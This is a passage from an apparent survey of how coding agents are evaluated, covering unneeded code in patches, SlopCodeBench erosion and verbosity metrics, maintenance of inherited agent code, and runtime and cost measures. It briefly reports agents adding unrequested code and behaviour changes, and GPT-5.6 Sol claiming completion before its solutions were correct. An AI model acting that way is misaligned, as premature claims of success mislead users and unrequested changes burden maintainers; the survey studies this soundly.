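| Blocks per patch | 4.5 | 28 |
| Share of extra edits: tests | 61% | 26% |
| Share of extra edits: code | 21% | 58% |
| Share of extra edits: documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Mean code necessity, agents | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Mean code necessity, developers | 0.864 | 0.785 |
| Models significantly above developers | 11 of 18 | 0 of 17 |
| Models significantly below developers | 3 of 18 | 2 of 17 |
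| Rank correlation with resolve rate | −0.10 | −0.59 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers outside test files, and 0.86 times as many when only code is counted. Including test files raises the ratio to 2.33, but that figure is misleading because it counts the agents' tests and not the developers' tests, which SWE-bench stores separately from the fix.

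On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were not needed to pass the tests. Only Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash did significantly worse than developers. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 resolved almost the same share of tasks (81.4% and 80.6%), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. A maintainer would therefore have over three times as many unneeded blocks to review from Gemini, a difference that the resolve rate does not reflect.

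On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Harder tasks explain little of this, since the correlation was still −0.52 when the researchers compared models on the same tasks. Stronger models may add more checks and options that nobody requested, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Some of that code could also provide useful behaviour that the tests don't cover.

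The harness affected code necessity much less than it affected patch size in the leaderboard comparison. When some of the models ran in other harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, their average code necessity changed by at most 0.016. But these were all recent commercial harnesses, while the leaderboard included much older research systems.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether their measure identifies anything that size does not. They treated a code block's position outside every function the developer had changed as a rough sign of unrequested work. When they compared one block from outside these functions with one from inside, the unneeded label correctly identified the outside block 72% of the time, counting ties as half. Block size did so 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Still, fewer than half of the blocks labelled unneeded were outside the functions the developer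 had changed, and no human reviewers have judged whether they would remove the labelled blocks.

### Why the comparison changes sign

The agents' 2.3-point lead over developers on SWE-bench Verified depends on judging what code is needed by the hidden tests alone. By that standard, 33% of the developers' code blocks are unneeded, which is implausible for code that maintainers reviewed and merged. For example, in the Django task about database passwords, the hidden test passes without the conversion to a string, so that conversion would count as unneeded if it were in a separate block.

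The researchers therefore added a stricter check. For each code block that the tests marked as unneeded, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote several calls to the changed code. The researchers ran these calls on the full patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's version. If removing the block changed the behaviour and the developer's version behaved like the full patch, they reclassified the block as needed.

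| What counts as needed | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden tests fail without the block | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| The same, or the block produces the developer's behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| The same as the first row, or the block changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The sign changes because, among the supposedly unneeded blocks that the researchers examined, the stricter check reclassified 84% of the developers' as needed but only 35% of the agents'. This difference was partly inevitable, because the developer's patch defines the right behaviour, so any block in it that changes behaviour agrees with the reference by definition. An agent's block has to match what the developer did, so a sensible addition that the developer did not think of still counts as unneeded.

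But for 45% of the agents' supposedly unneeded blocks, the check showed that the developer's version behaved as if the block weren't there. In these cases, the agent had changed what the program does in a way that the developer hadn't. Only 11% of the blocks made no difference to any of the calls, so most of this code affects the program's behaviour, and a reviewer has to work out whether each change is acceptable.

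In the third row, agents get credit for all such changes, requested or not, which puts them slightly ahead again. The study therefore doesn't show whether agents write leaner or more bloated code than developers, but it does show that most of the extra length in these agents' patches comes from tests and documentation.

### Blocks that depend on each other

Reverting one block at a time gives wrong answers when two blocks interact. Suppose the shop's CSV export crashes when there are no orders. The agent adds a check for an empty list to the button's code and an identical check to the export function. The hidden test presses the button with no orders. Either check alone prevents the crash, so each looks removable, but the crash returns if both are removed.

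Suppose an existing function, `format_price(amount)`, is called in only one place. The agent adds a required `currency` parameter, which nobody asked for, and changes the call to supply it. If the evaluator undoes only one of these changes, the call passes the wrong number of arguments and the program crashes. Each change therefore looks needed when tested alone, even though the program works with both undone.

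| | Duplicate checks | Changed function and its only call |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after reverting one block | Pass | Fail |
| Tests after reverting the other | Pass | Fail |
| Tests after reverting both | Fail | Pass |
| Blocks that necessity precision counts as needed | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Blocks really needed | 1 | 0 |

The result is different when the agent adds a new function and one call to it. Removing the call does no harm, because the function then sits unused, but removing the function makes the call crash. Only the function looks needed, even if the task required neither. Rules based on reading the code can have the same weakness. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), for example, counts a new helper function as required whenever a function the agent had to write calls it.

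An evaluator can handle duplicate checks by keeping each successful removal in place before trying the next. Once the first check is gone, removing the second makes the test fail, so one stays. Such cases seem rare. When Goel and colleagues simultaneously removed all 2,717 blocks that were unneeded under the stricter check, only 14 of 6,724 patches broke.

They did not measure how often two unneeded blocks both seem necessary because reverting either one alone breaks the code, as can happen with a changed function and its call. Testing every pair would be slow, since a DeepSWE patch with 28 blocks has 378 pairs. A faster approach would be to revert a function together with all the calls to it that the patch added or changed. Until someone does this, the code necessity scores may be too high for agents that make many linked changes.

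### Removing unneeded code automatically

A user doesn't have the hidden tests, so Goel and colleagues tried two ways to clean up patches without them. In a *self-audit*, the model tries to justify each block of its finished patch and drops those it can't. In *pruning*, a program removes each code block in turn and leaves it out if the remaining tests still pass. The researchers judged both methods on SWE-bench Verified by the stricter check.

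| Method | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Share of unneeded blocks removed | Patches that still resolve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with those and the project's existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning found nearly twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of its mistakes involved behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests covered. The last column also understates the risk of breaking a patch. Pruning was possible for only 2,495 patches, and 1,468 of those had a single code block, which the program never removes. All the broken patches must therefore be among the other 1,027, about a quarter of which stopped working.

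Stopping the agent earlier would not help much either. Discarding all edits made after the agent's own tests first passed raised code necessity only from 0.700 to 0.710. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix itself, and only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks while exploring or debugging. A harness that deletes debugging leftovers would therefore do little to reduce bloat in these models' code, even though such leftovers dominated the largest patches in the leaderboard comparison.

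### Tests that the agent adds

Counting added tests as bloat would penalise agents for work that many maintainers require, even though these tests make a patch longer and aren't needed to pass the hidden tests. METR's pilot study, for example, treated inadequate tests as a fault. In Goel and colleagues' data, 81.5% of the agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file, and 60% of all the lines that agents changed were in test files.

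When necessity precision includes tests, a low score can reflect test changes rather than unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 0.848 over all blocks and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 0.273, largely because Sonnet changed tests in 45 of its 367 patches and GPT-6.1 Sol changed them in all 377. For code alone, the two models score similarly, at 0.929 and 0.887.

To find out whether the added tests were useful, the researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests. About 5% of all the bugs escaped the hidden tests but were caught by tests that agents had added or strengthened. Most of the agents' tests were therefore useful, unlike files that only print values.

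Some added tests check code that should not be there. Among patches with both unneeded code and new tests, 38% of the test blocks referred to names found only in the unneeded code. Those tests fail if a maintainer later deletes that code, so pruning that relies on the agent's own tests will leave it in place. Evaluators should report the amount of test code separately from whether the patch's other code was needed, and judge the tests by the bugs they catch and by whether the behaviour they check was wanted.

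## How bloat builds up over repeated changes

You can only find out whether code is easy to extend by extending it. Suppose an agent writes the shop's CSV export as one function that fetches the orders, formats the dates and writes the file. The function passes its tests and contains nothing unneeded, so its necessity precision is perfect. Then the shop asks for the same export as a spreadsheet, then as JSON, then for customers as well as orders. If the agent adds more branches to the function each time, it will soon be hard to change safely, whereas each new format would take a few lines if the agent had kept fetching and formatting apart. A test of the first submission can't distinguish the two designs.

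Testing many separate tasks doesn't measure how bloat builds up if each task starts from code that the project's developers wrote, as in SWE-bench. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they extended a finished reference program than when they built on their own work over several rounds. The agent with the best score on the reference programs came third on its own code. Agents may do worse on their own code because it is awkward to extend, which bloat can explain, or because it contains old mistakes that make later tests fail. Better tests would be the remedy for those mistakes.

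### How SlopCodeBench works

"Slop" is slang for low-quality material that AI produces in large amounts. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how it accumulates in code. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight *checkpoints*, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty directory. At each later one, it gets new requirements and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier conversation, so it has to read the code to understand it.

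The specifications describe only a program's external behaviour, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent chooses the files and functions itself, and the hidden tests run the program only from outside. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version looks for text patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints.

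There are three solve rates. A checkpoint counts as *core* solved if the program passes the tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows. It counts as solved *in isolation* if the program also passes the checkpoint's hidden tests for edge cases and error handling. Strict success requires passing all of these tests and every test from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail.

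### Structural erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion starts from *cyclomatic complexity*, which is roughly the number of decisions in a function (each `if` or loop, for example) plus one. Orlanski and colleagues give each function $f$ a *complexity mass* that combines its cyclomatic complexity, $CC$, with its number of source lines, $SLOC$:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}.$$

The square root keeps length from dominating. Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

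$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}.$$

Suppose a program has three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | 4 | 25 | $4 \times 5 = 20$ |
| Format a date | 5 | 16 | $5 \times 4 = 20$ |
| Export the orders | 12 | 100 | $12 \times 10 = 120$ |

Only the export function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is $120/160 = 0.75$.

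The export function makes 11 decisions. If an agent splits it in the middle, the result might be two 50-line functions that run one after the other, one with six decisions and one with five. Their complexities are 7 and 6, so no function exceeds 10 and erosion falls to zero, even though the program still makes the same decisions in the same order. Two shorter functions may be easier to read, but splitting at an arbitrary point can also force the reader to jump between them.

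Erosion can also rise when a program gets simpler. If nothing uses the two small functions and the agent deletes them, only the export function is left and erosion goes from 0.75 to 1. An agent can also lower erosion by adding small functions that nobody needs.

Verbosity covers some of that waste. It is the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as a hand-written loop that finds a minimum when Python has a function for it:

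$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}.$$

A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 30 flagged lines and 20 duplicated ones, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is $40/200 = 0.2$. Verbosity is also a share, so adding 200 lines of tidy but unrequested code would halve it, which is why neither measure replaces a line count.

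### Solve rates and decay

The first four rows of this table come from the 2026 paper. The rest come from Snorkel AI's undated *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, which includes newer models.

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
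| GPT-5.4, high | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
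| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

None of the 15 models in the paper completed a whole problem without failing a test. Newer models have barely improved, with GPT-6 Astra passing every test at 16.3% of checkpoints, only three checkpoints more than GPT-5.5's 14.8%. These scores are lower than might be expected from models that solve nearly all of the repaired SWE-bench Pro. The hidden tests may partly explain this, because they cover edge cases that the specification doesn't state and agents have to infer. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed the tests against the specifications, but SWE-bench Pro's original tests had also passed its makers' checks.

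In the paper, erosion rose during 77% of trajectories and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. Some of that increase is inevitable in a growing program, but the average complexity of the most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which had a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options. Such copying also explains the rise in verbosity, since duplication grew by 96% while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

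More reasoning makes the code look cleaner, but it doesn't always help the agent solve more problems. At extra-high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 had much lower erosion and verbosity than at medium effort, but it solved three fewer checkpoints and cost four times as much. GPT-6 Astra also wrote cleaner code at extra-high effort, and it solved three more checkpoints at about three times the cost. The leaderboard's three rows for GPT-5.4 can mislead readers because they have the same settings but different scores. The scores match three different prompts in the paper, and the lowest erosion (0.28) comes from a prompt that asked for clean code.

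### Agents' programs and human repositories

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They also measured up to 30 randomly chosen commits (saved changes) from each one's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
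| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

So the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code and twice as eroded, but the two groups did different work. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a human step is the gap between two sampled commits in a project that people have maintained for years. Small command-line programs may well concentrate more of their logic in one function than large libraries. To separate the effect of authorship from that of project type, people would have to solve the same 36 problems.

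Duplication can also be deliberate. The `transformers` library has a verbosity of 0.45, above the agents' average, because its maintainers accept the repetition that comes with keeping a separate implementation for each family of models.

The verbosity comparison is already out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.16 at extra-high effort, which is below the human average if Snorkel AI used the same rules as the paper. The paper mentions 137 rules and the leaderboard 205, but their scores for older models agree. Every model in the table above still has higher erosion than the human average.

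### Asking for cleaner code

The standard prompt is only an instruction to implement the specification. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as unusual defensive checks, trivial wrappers and heavy nesting. The "plan-first" prompt requires a plan before any code. These are the results for GPT-5.5.

| | Standard | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
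|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| Isolated | 28.1% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Core | 66.8% | 63.3% | 67.3% |
| Erosion | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Verbosity | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Cost per checkpoint | $1.51 | $1.68 | $1.61 |

With the anti-slop prompt, erosion fell by more than half, but the agent solved 11 fewer checkpoints and cost 11% more. The drop in solved checkpoints may be partly due to chance, because the study reports only one run per model and prompt, and a single early mistake can fail a whole series of checkpoints. With the same prompt, GPT-5.3 Codex kept its strict rate of 11.2%, while GPT-5.4's strict rate fell from 10.7% to 9.2% and its isolated rate rose by two points. The prompt itself may also have contributed to the drop, since it discourages defensive checks and some hidden tests cover error handling.

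The gain in quality needs a similar caveat because the prompt forbids oversized functions, long `if`/`else` ladders and variables that the code uses only once, which are close to what the two measures count. An agent that obeys the prompt will score better whether or not its program is easier to extend. The prompts also had little effect on how fast the code got worse. It started cleaner, but the measures still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only combination whose code improved from start to finish.

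### Whether the metrics predict later work

If erosion makes code harder to extend, agents should do worse on the checkpoint that follows a badly eroded one. Orlanski and colleagues correlated several properties of the code with the next checkpoint's pass rate and cost.

| Property of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
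| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next change will succeed and only weakly predicts what it will cost. Other thresholds and size terms gave similar results. Line count predicts both better, but length may not be the cause, because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, where the work may be harder anyway. On this evidence, erosion describes how the code looks but doesn't predict how hard it will be to maintain.

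Researchers had doubts about such metrics long before coding agents. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of software metrics, notes that how well they predict maintenance effort varies greatly between languages and studies. It calls cyclomatic complexity an indicator of structure, not a validated measure of maintainability. The metrics can also conflict with a programmer's purpose. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examined agents' changes that were meant to improve readability and found that the Maintainability Index, an older composite metric, got worse in 56.1% of them. The index penalises length, so making code clearer but longer can lower it.

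There is better evidence for CodeHealth, a commercial metric from CodeScene that rates files from 1 to 10 and deducts points for more than 25 kinds of structural problem. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) is a preregistered study of 465 pull requests by agents. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for reviewing and fixing the code, after adjustment for the size of the change, the language and the repository. Most of the difference seems to come from the review, where agents took more turns on code with lower scores without raising more comments. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) suggests that the structure of nearby code affects how often an agent rereads it, which may explain the difference, though that study tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. These effects on token use are modest, and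 they do not show that later changes succeed more often.

### Agents that inherit agents' code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* runs a direct test by giving the same agent the same task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code. The tasks come from four existing benchmarks. For each task, the researchers emptied the functions that a solution would have to change and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewritten code only if it passed tests of the original behaviour. An agent then attempted the benchmark task on either the rewritten or the original code.

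Agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. The complexity and length of the inherited code didn't explain which version led to success, but changes in how it checked input or handled errors partly did. When the two versions differed in that respect, the odds that only the human version led to success, rather than only the agent's, were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, the human code might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code continues with an empty one. The tests of the original behaviour don't detect the difference, but it can matter for the next task. This resembles an undetected bug more than bloat. Even so, a language model judge traced only about a fifth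 of the failures it examined to such differences.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate broken code from awkward code more clearly. They assembled 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. Five systems, each with two models, attempted the second and third changes starting both from the developers' earlier patches and from the agent's own.

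| Later tasks | Number | New task solved: difference on own code | New task solved and earlier tests pass: difference on own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Inherited code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Inherited code passes earlier tests, next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 points (95% interval −3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 points (−0.5 to +6.1) |

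Two-thirds of the inherited programs already failed earlier tests, and agents got all tests passing in only 1.9% of those cases. In one repository, the agent's first change processed its input wrongly, and the agent reused the faulty logic in the next task. But when the inherited code worked, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'.

This is good evidence that broken behaviour is the main problem over two or three changes, but weaker evidence about bloat. The developers' patches had a median of 17 lines, and an agent never inherited more than two of its own changes, so bloat had little time to build up. Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of the inherited code that made the next task fail, including excess lines and complexity. They found none, but they had only 36 such failures to analyse. Their interval for the effect of each standard deviation of excess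 lines ranges from halving the odds of failure to nearly tripling them.

The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because a true drop of three points on the new task would fit both. In the earlier study, every rewritten function was one that the next task had to change, while 55 of Pan and colleagues' 200 later tasks were independent of the earlier ones, which would make awkward code less of an obstacle.

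### People who inherit AI-assisted code

Agents may tolerate code that people find tiresome, or the reverse. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled trial with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Then 75 others, assigned at random, each extended one of those solutions without AI. The median time was 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.56$). The quality of the resulting code did not differ significantly either.

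The trial rules out a very large harm but not a moderate one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is over a fifth of the control group's median. Each solution went through only one further change. The trial took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used code completion and chat, so it tested code written with a person steering throughout.

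It also shows how a quality metric can miss bloat. The typical AI-assisted solution was not long, with a median of 123 added lines against 166 without AI. But one participant who let the AI do as much as possible added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library. That solution had the second-highest CodeHealth of all, and the highest went to another AI user, who had added 3,094 lines. CodeHealth averages over files, so clean but unnecessary code doesn't lower it. (Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the metric.)

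Records from real projects are mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents, from December 2024 to July 2025, and a matched set by people. Projects later reverted 6.1% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Devin, another commercial agent. A low revert rate suggests few serious faults, but it is weaker evidence about bloat, because maintainers seldom revert a working change just for being too long.

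*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* cites several analyses of GitHub that found more duplication and more rewriting of recent code as AI assistants spread. The human repositories in SlopCodeBench show a much smaller change. In the 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, median verbosity rose by 0.002 and median erosion by 0.014, though the data don't identify which projects used AI. Maintainers who review and trim what agents write may be preventing the decay seen in the benchmark, where nobody intervenes between checkpoints. Testing this would require a trial in which people maintain programs that agents have changed many times, with and without review between changes.

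## Runtime and cost

A coding agent's runtime can mean how long the agent works or how long the program it wrote takes to run. An evaluator has to measure both times separately. In the invented shop example, agent B worked for 20 minutes and agent A for five, but agent B's CSV export could still run faster.

### Time, tokens and money

*Wall-clock time* is the time between the start and end of a trial. Artificial Analysis counts only the time the agent is running, excluding environment startup and grading. Much of the remaining time still depends on the vendor's servers. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 long command-line tasks, with a limit of three hours per task. The agents spent 48% to 76% of their time waiting for the model to respond, depending on the model. A step took 23 seconds with MiniMax M3 and 141 seconds with Hunyuan hy4. A busy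 server lengthens these waits, and some vendors sell faster service at a different rate, as Xiaomi did in October 2026, according to Amplifying's price list.

Parallel tool calls also distort runtime measurements. If an agent starts three two-minute test runs at once, they may finish in two minutes instead of six. In a container with a single processor core, the same runs could take the full six.

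Token counts don't depend on server load, but the price per token varies widely between models. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCodex*, a comparison from summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna used 15.5 million tokens per task at maximum effort and cost $0.31, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 13.2 million and cost $7.08.

Most of these tokens are input, because the harness sends the whole growing prompt again at every step. Vendors can keep the part they have already processed in a *cache* and charge less for reading it again. If $T$ stands for the number of tokens of each kind and $p$ for their price, a trial costs

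$$C = p_{\text{new}}T_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{cached}}T_{\text{cached}} + p_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}},$$

plus any charge for writing to the cache. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it charged $4 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million cached ones and $20 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Suppose a trial has 10 million input tokens, 97% of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens. It costs $1.20 + $1.94 + $1.00 = $4.14. Without a cache it would cost $41.

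Cost figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Li and colleagues applied no cache discount, and their figures for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort come to about $2 per million tokens, compared with about $0.53 in Artificial Analysis' figures for the same model and effort, which include the discount. Cost also depends on which company hosts the model. SWE-rebench, a monthly leaderboard, priced cached tokens at the full input rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next because many companies that host this model don't offer caching.

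Researchers who run open models on their own hardware can report GPU-hours instead of dollars. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, multiplied each task's wall-clock time by the number of GPUs. They ran up to 30 tasks at once on the same GPUs and counted each task as if it had the GPUs to itself. This makes tasks comparable, but the total can be up to 30 times the GPU time they actually used.

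### Cost per attempt and cost per success

A user pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an attempt costs $c$ on average and a share $s$ of attempts succeed, the cost per solved task is $c/s$. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Tasks solved | 20 | 80 |
| Total cost | $100 | $250 |
| Cost per solved task | $5.00 | $3.13 |
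| The same, with $10 of a programmer's time to review each submission | $55.00 | $15.63 |

Agent P costs less per attempt but more per success, and the gap widens if someone has to read its 80 failed patches. If an agent never succeeds, its cost per success has no limit. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of improvements such as better coding style, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4.1 used the least time and the fewest tokens but made no successful improvements.

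Li and colleagues' October 2026 results include a reversal. They counted a task as solved at 95% or more of the available score.

| Model | Tasks solved (of 77) | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | $3.71 | $19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 | $18.83 | $121 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $32.09 | $145 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 | $37.31 | $192 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | $67.60 | $163 |
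| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $397.16 | $838 |

Li and colleagues give the first and last figures in the right-hand column, and the others can be calculated from the rest of the table. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost just over half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol per task but more per solved task, though the two models ran in different harnesses.

Cost per success favours agents that solve only the easy tasks. Hunyuan hy4 is by far the cheapest here at $19 per success, but it can't do some tasks that the more expensive agents solve. The cost of each additional solved task is more informative. Going from hy4 to GPT-5.6 Sol adds 17 solved tasks at about $290 each, and going from Sol to GPT-6 Astra adds five at about $5,100 each.

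$c/s$ also doesn't give the cost of retrying one task until it works, since some tasks are too hard for an agent however often it tries. *FC-SWE* (2026) reports results for up to 11 attempts on each of 500 tasks, stopping when the tests pass. The untrained model solved 27.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If every attempt at every task had that same chance of success, 11 attempts would solve 97% of the tasks, but they solved only 61.1%. The second attempt used about 20 million tokens for each additional task solved, and the eleventh used about 157 million.

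Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* cites a 2025 study in which failed attempts used four times the resources of successful ones on average. For every model in Li and colleagues' tests, at least 83% of the spending went to tasks the model never solved. This was partly because their harness checked each claim of completion and sent the agent back to work if the solution was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol first claimed to be finished after a median of eight minutes. An ordinary user has no hidden tests to reject such a claim, so an agent might stop there, which would cost less but solve fewer tasks.

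### Time limits and spending caps

When a benchmark sets a time limit, an agent that works too slowly fails the task. In September 2025, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed the score of the apparent leader, an agent called OB-1, from their leaderboard. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OB-1's developers had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks have a five-minute limit. OB-1 regained first place after its developers resubmitted with the correct limits, so the extra time had not decided its ranking.

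A time limit can change a model's ranking. Hunyuan hy4 solved tasks in a median of 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but its steps are so slow that it completed fewer than 80 in three hours. With a one-hour limit, it would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. Zhou and colleagues left DeepSeek's models out of their main comparison because pilot runs took too long.

For this reason, evaluators should report success as a function of the budget. Let $r_i(b)$ be 1 if the agent has solved task $i$ by the time it has used a budget $b$ of minutes, tokens or dollars. Then

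$$S(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(b)$$

gives a curve that rises with $b$, and a conventional score is a single point on it. Two curves can meet or cross. On the 47 tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark that don't involve reconstructing a program's behaviour, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both had a mean score of 0.53 after one hour. After three hours, Sol led by 0.58 to 0.56.

The curve also shows that later spending yields fewer solutions per dollar. Across all 15 models, the first hour produced 58% of the solutions with 18% of the spending, while the third hour produced 21% of the solutions with 51% of the spending. That comes to about $90 per solution in the first hour and $708 in the third, though the lack of a cache discount exaggerates the difference, because late steps resend the longest prompts.

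An evaluator can use one long run to work out the results for shorter limits only if the agent would have worked the same way under them, and an agent that knows its limit may work differently. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that, on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 50 tool calls, telling a Gemini 3 Flash agent how much of its budget was left raised its resolve rate from 36.8% to 55.4%. Ma and colleagues added a counter of used commands to mini-SWE-agent because, without one, agents tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing. Agents are told the time limit in FrontierSWE but not in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a similar benchmark of 20 very long tasks.

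Developers can also use a time limit to save money. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that tries a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, for up to two hours and switches to the larger GLM-4.7 if the small one fails. This used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than running the large model alone, but the average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6. The saving may be smaller in practice, because the simulated system used the benchmark's own tests to detect whether the small model had failed.

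### What leaderboards publish

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes the index that the company has published since May 2026. The current version, 2.1, dates from November. It averages three benchmarks, with three attempts at each task, and an attempt that exceeds the time limit scores zero. The company also publishes a cost per task based on what customers would pay at per-token prices, although many programmers pay for a subscription instead.

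The figures below are from version 1.3, used in July and August 2026. Its three benchmarks were all pass-or-fail, so dividing the cost by the index gives a rough cost per success.

| Model and effort | Index | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Tokens (millions) | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
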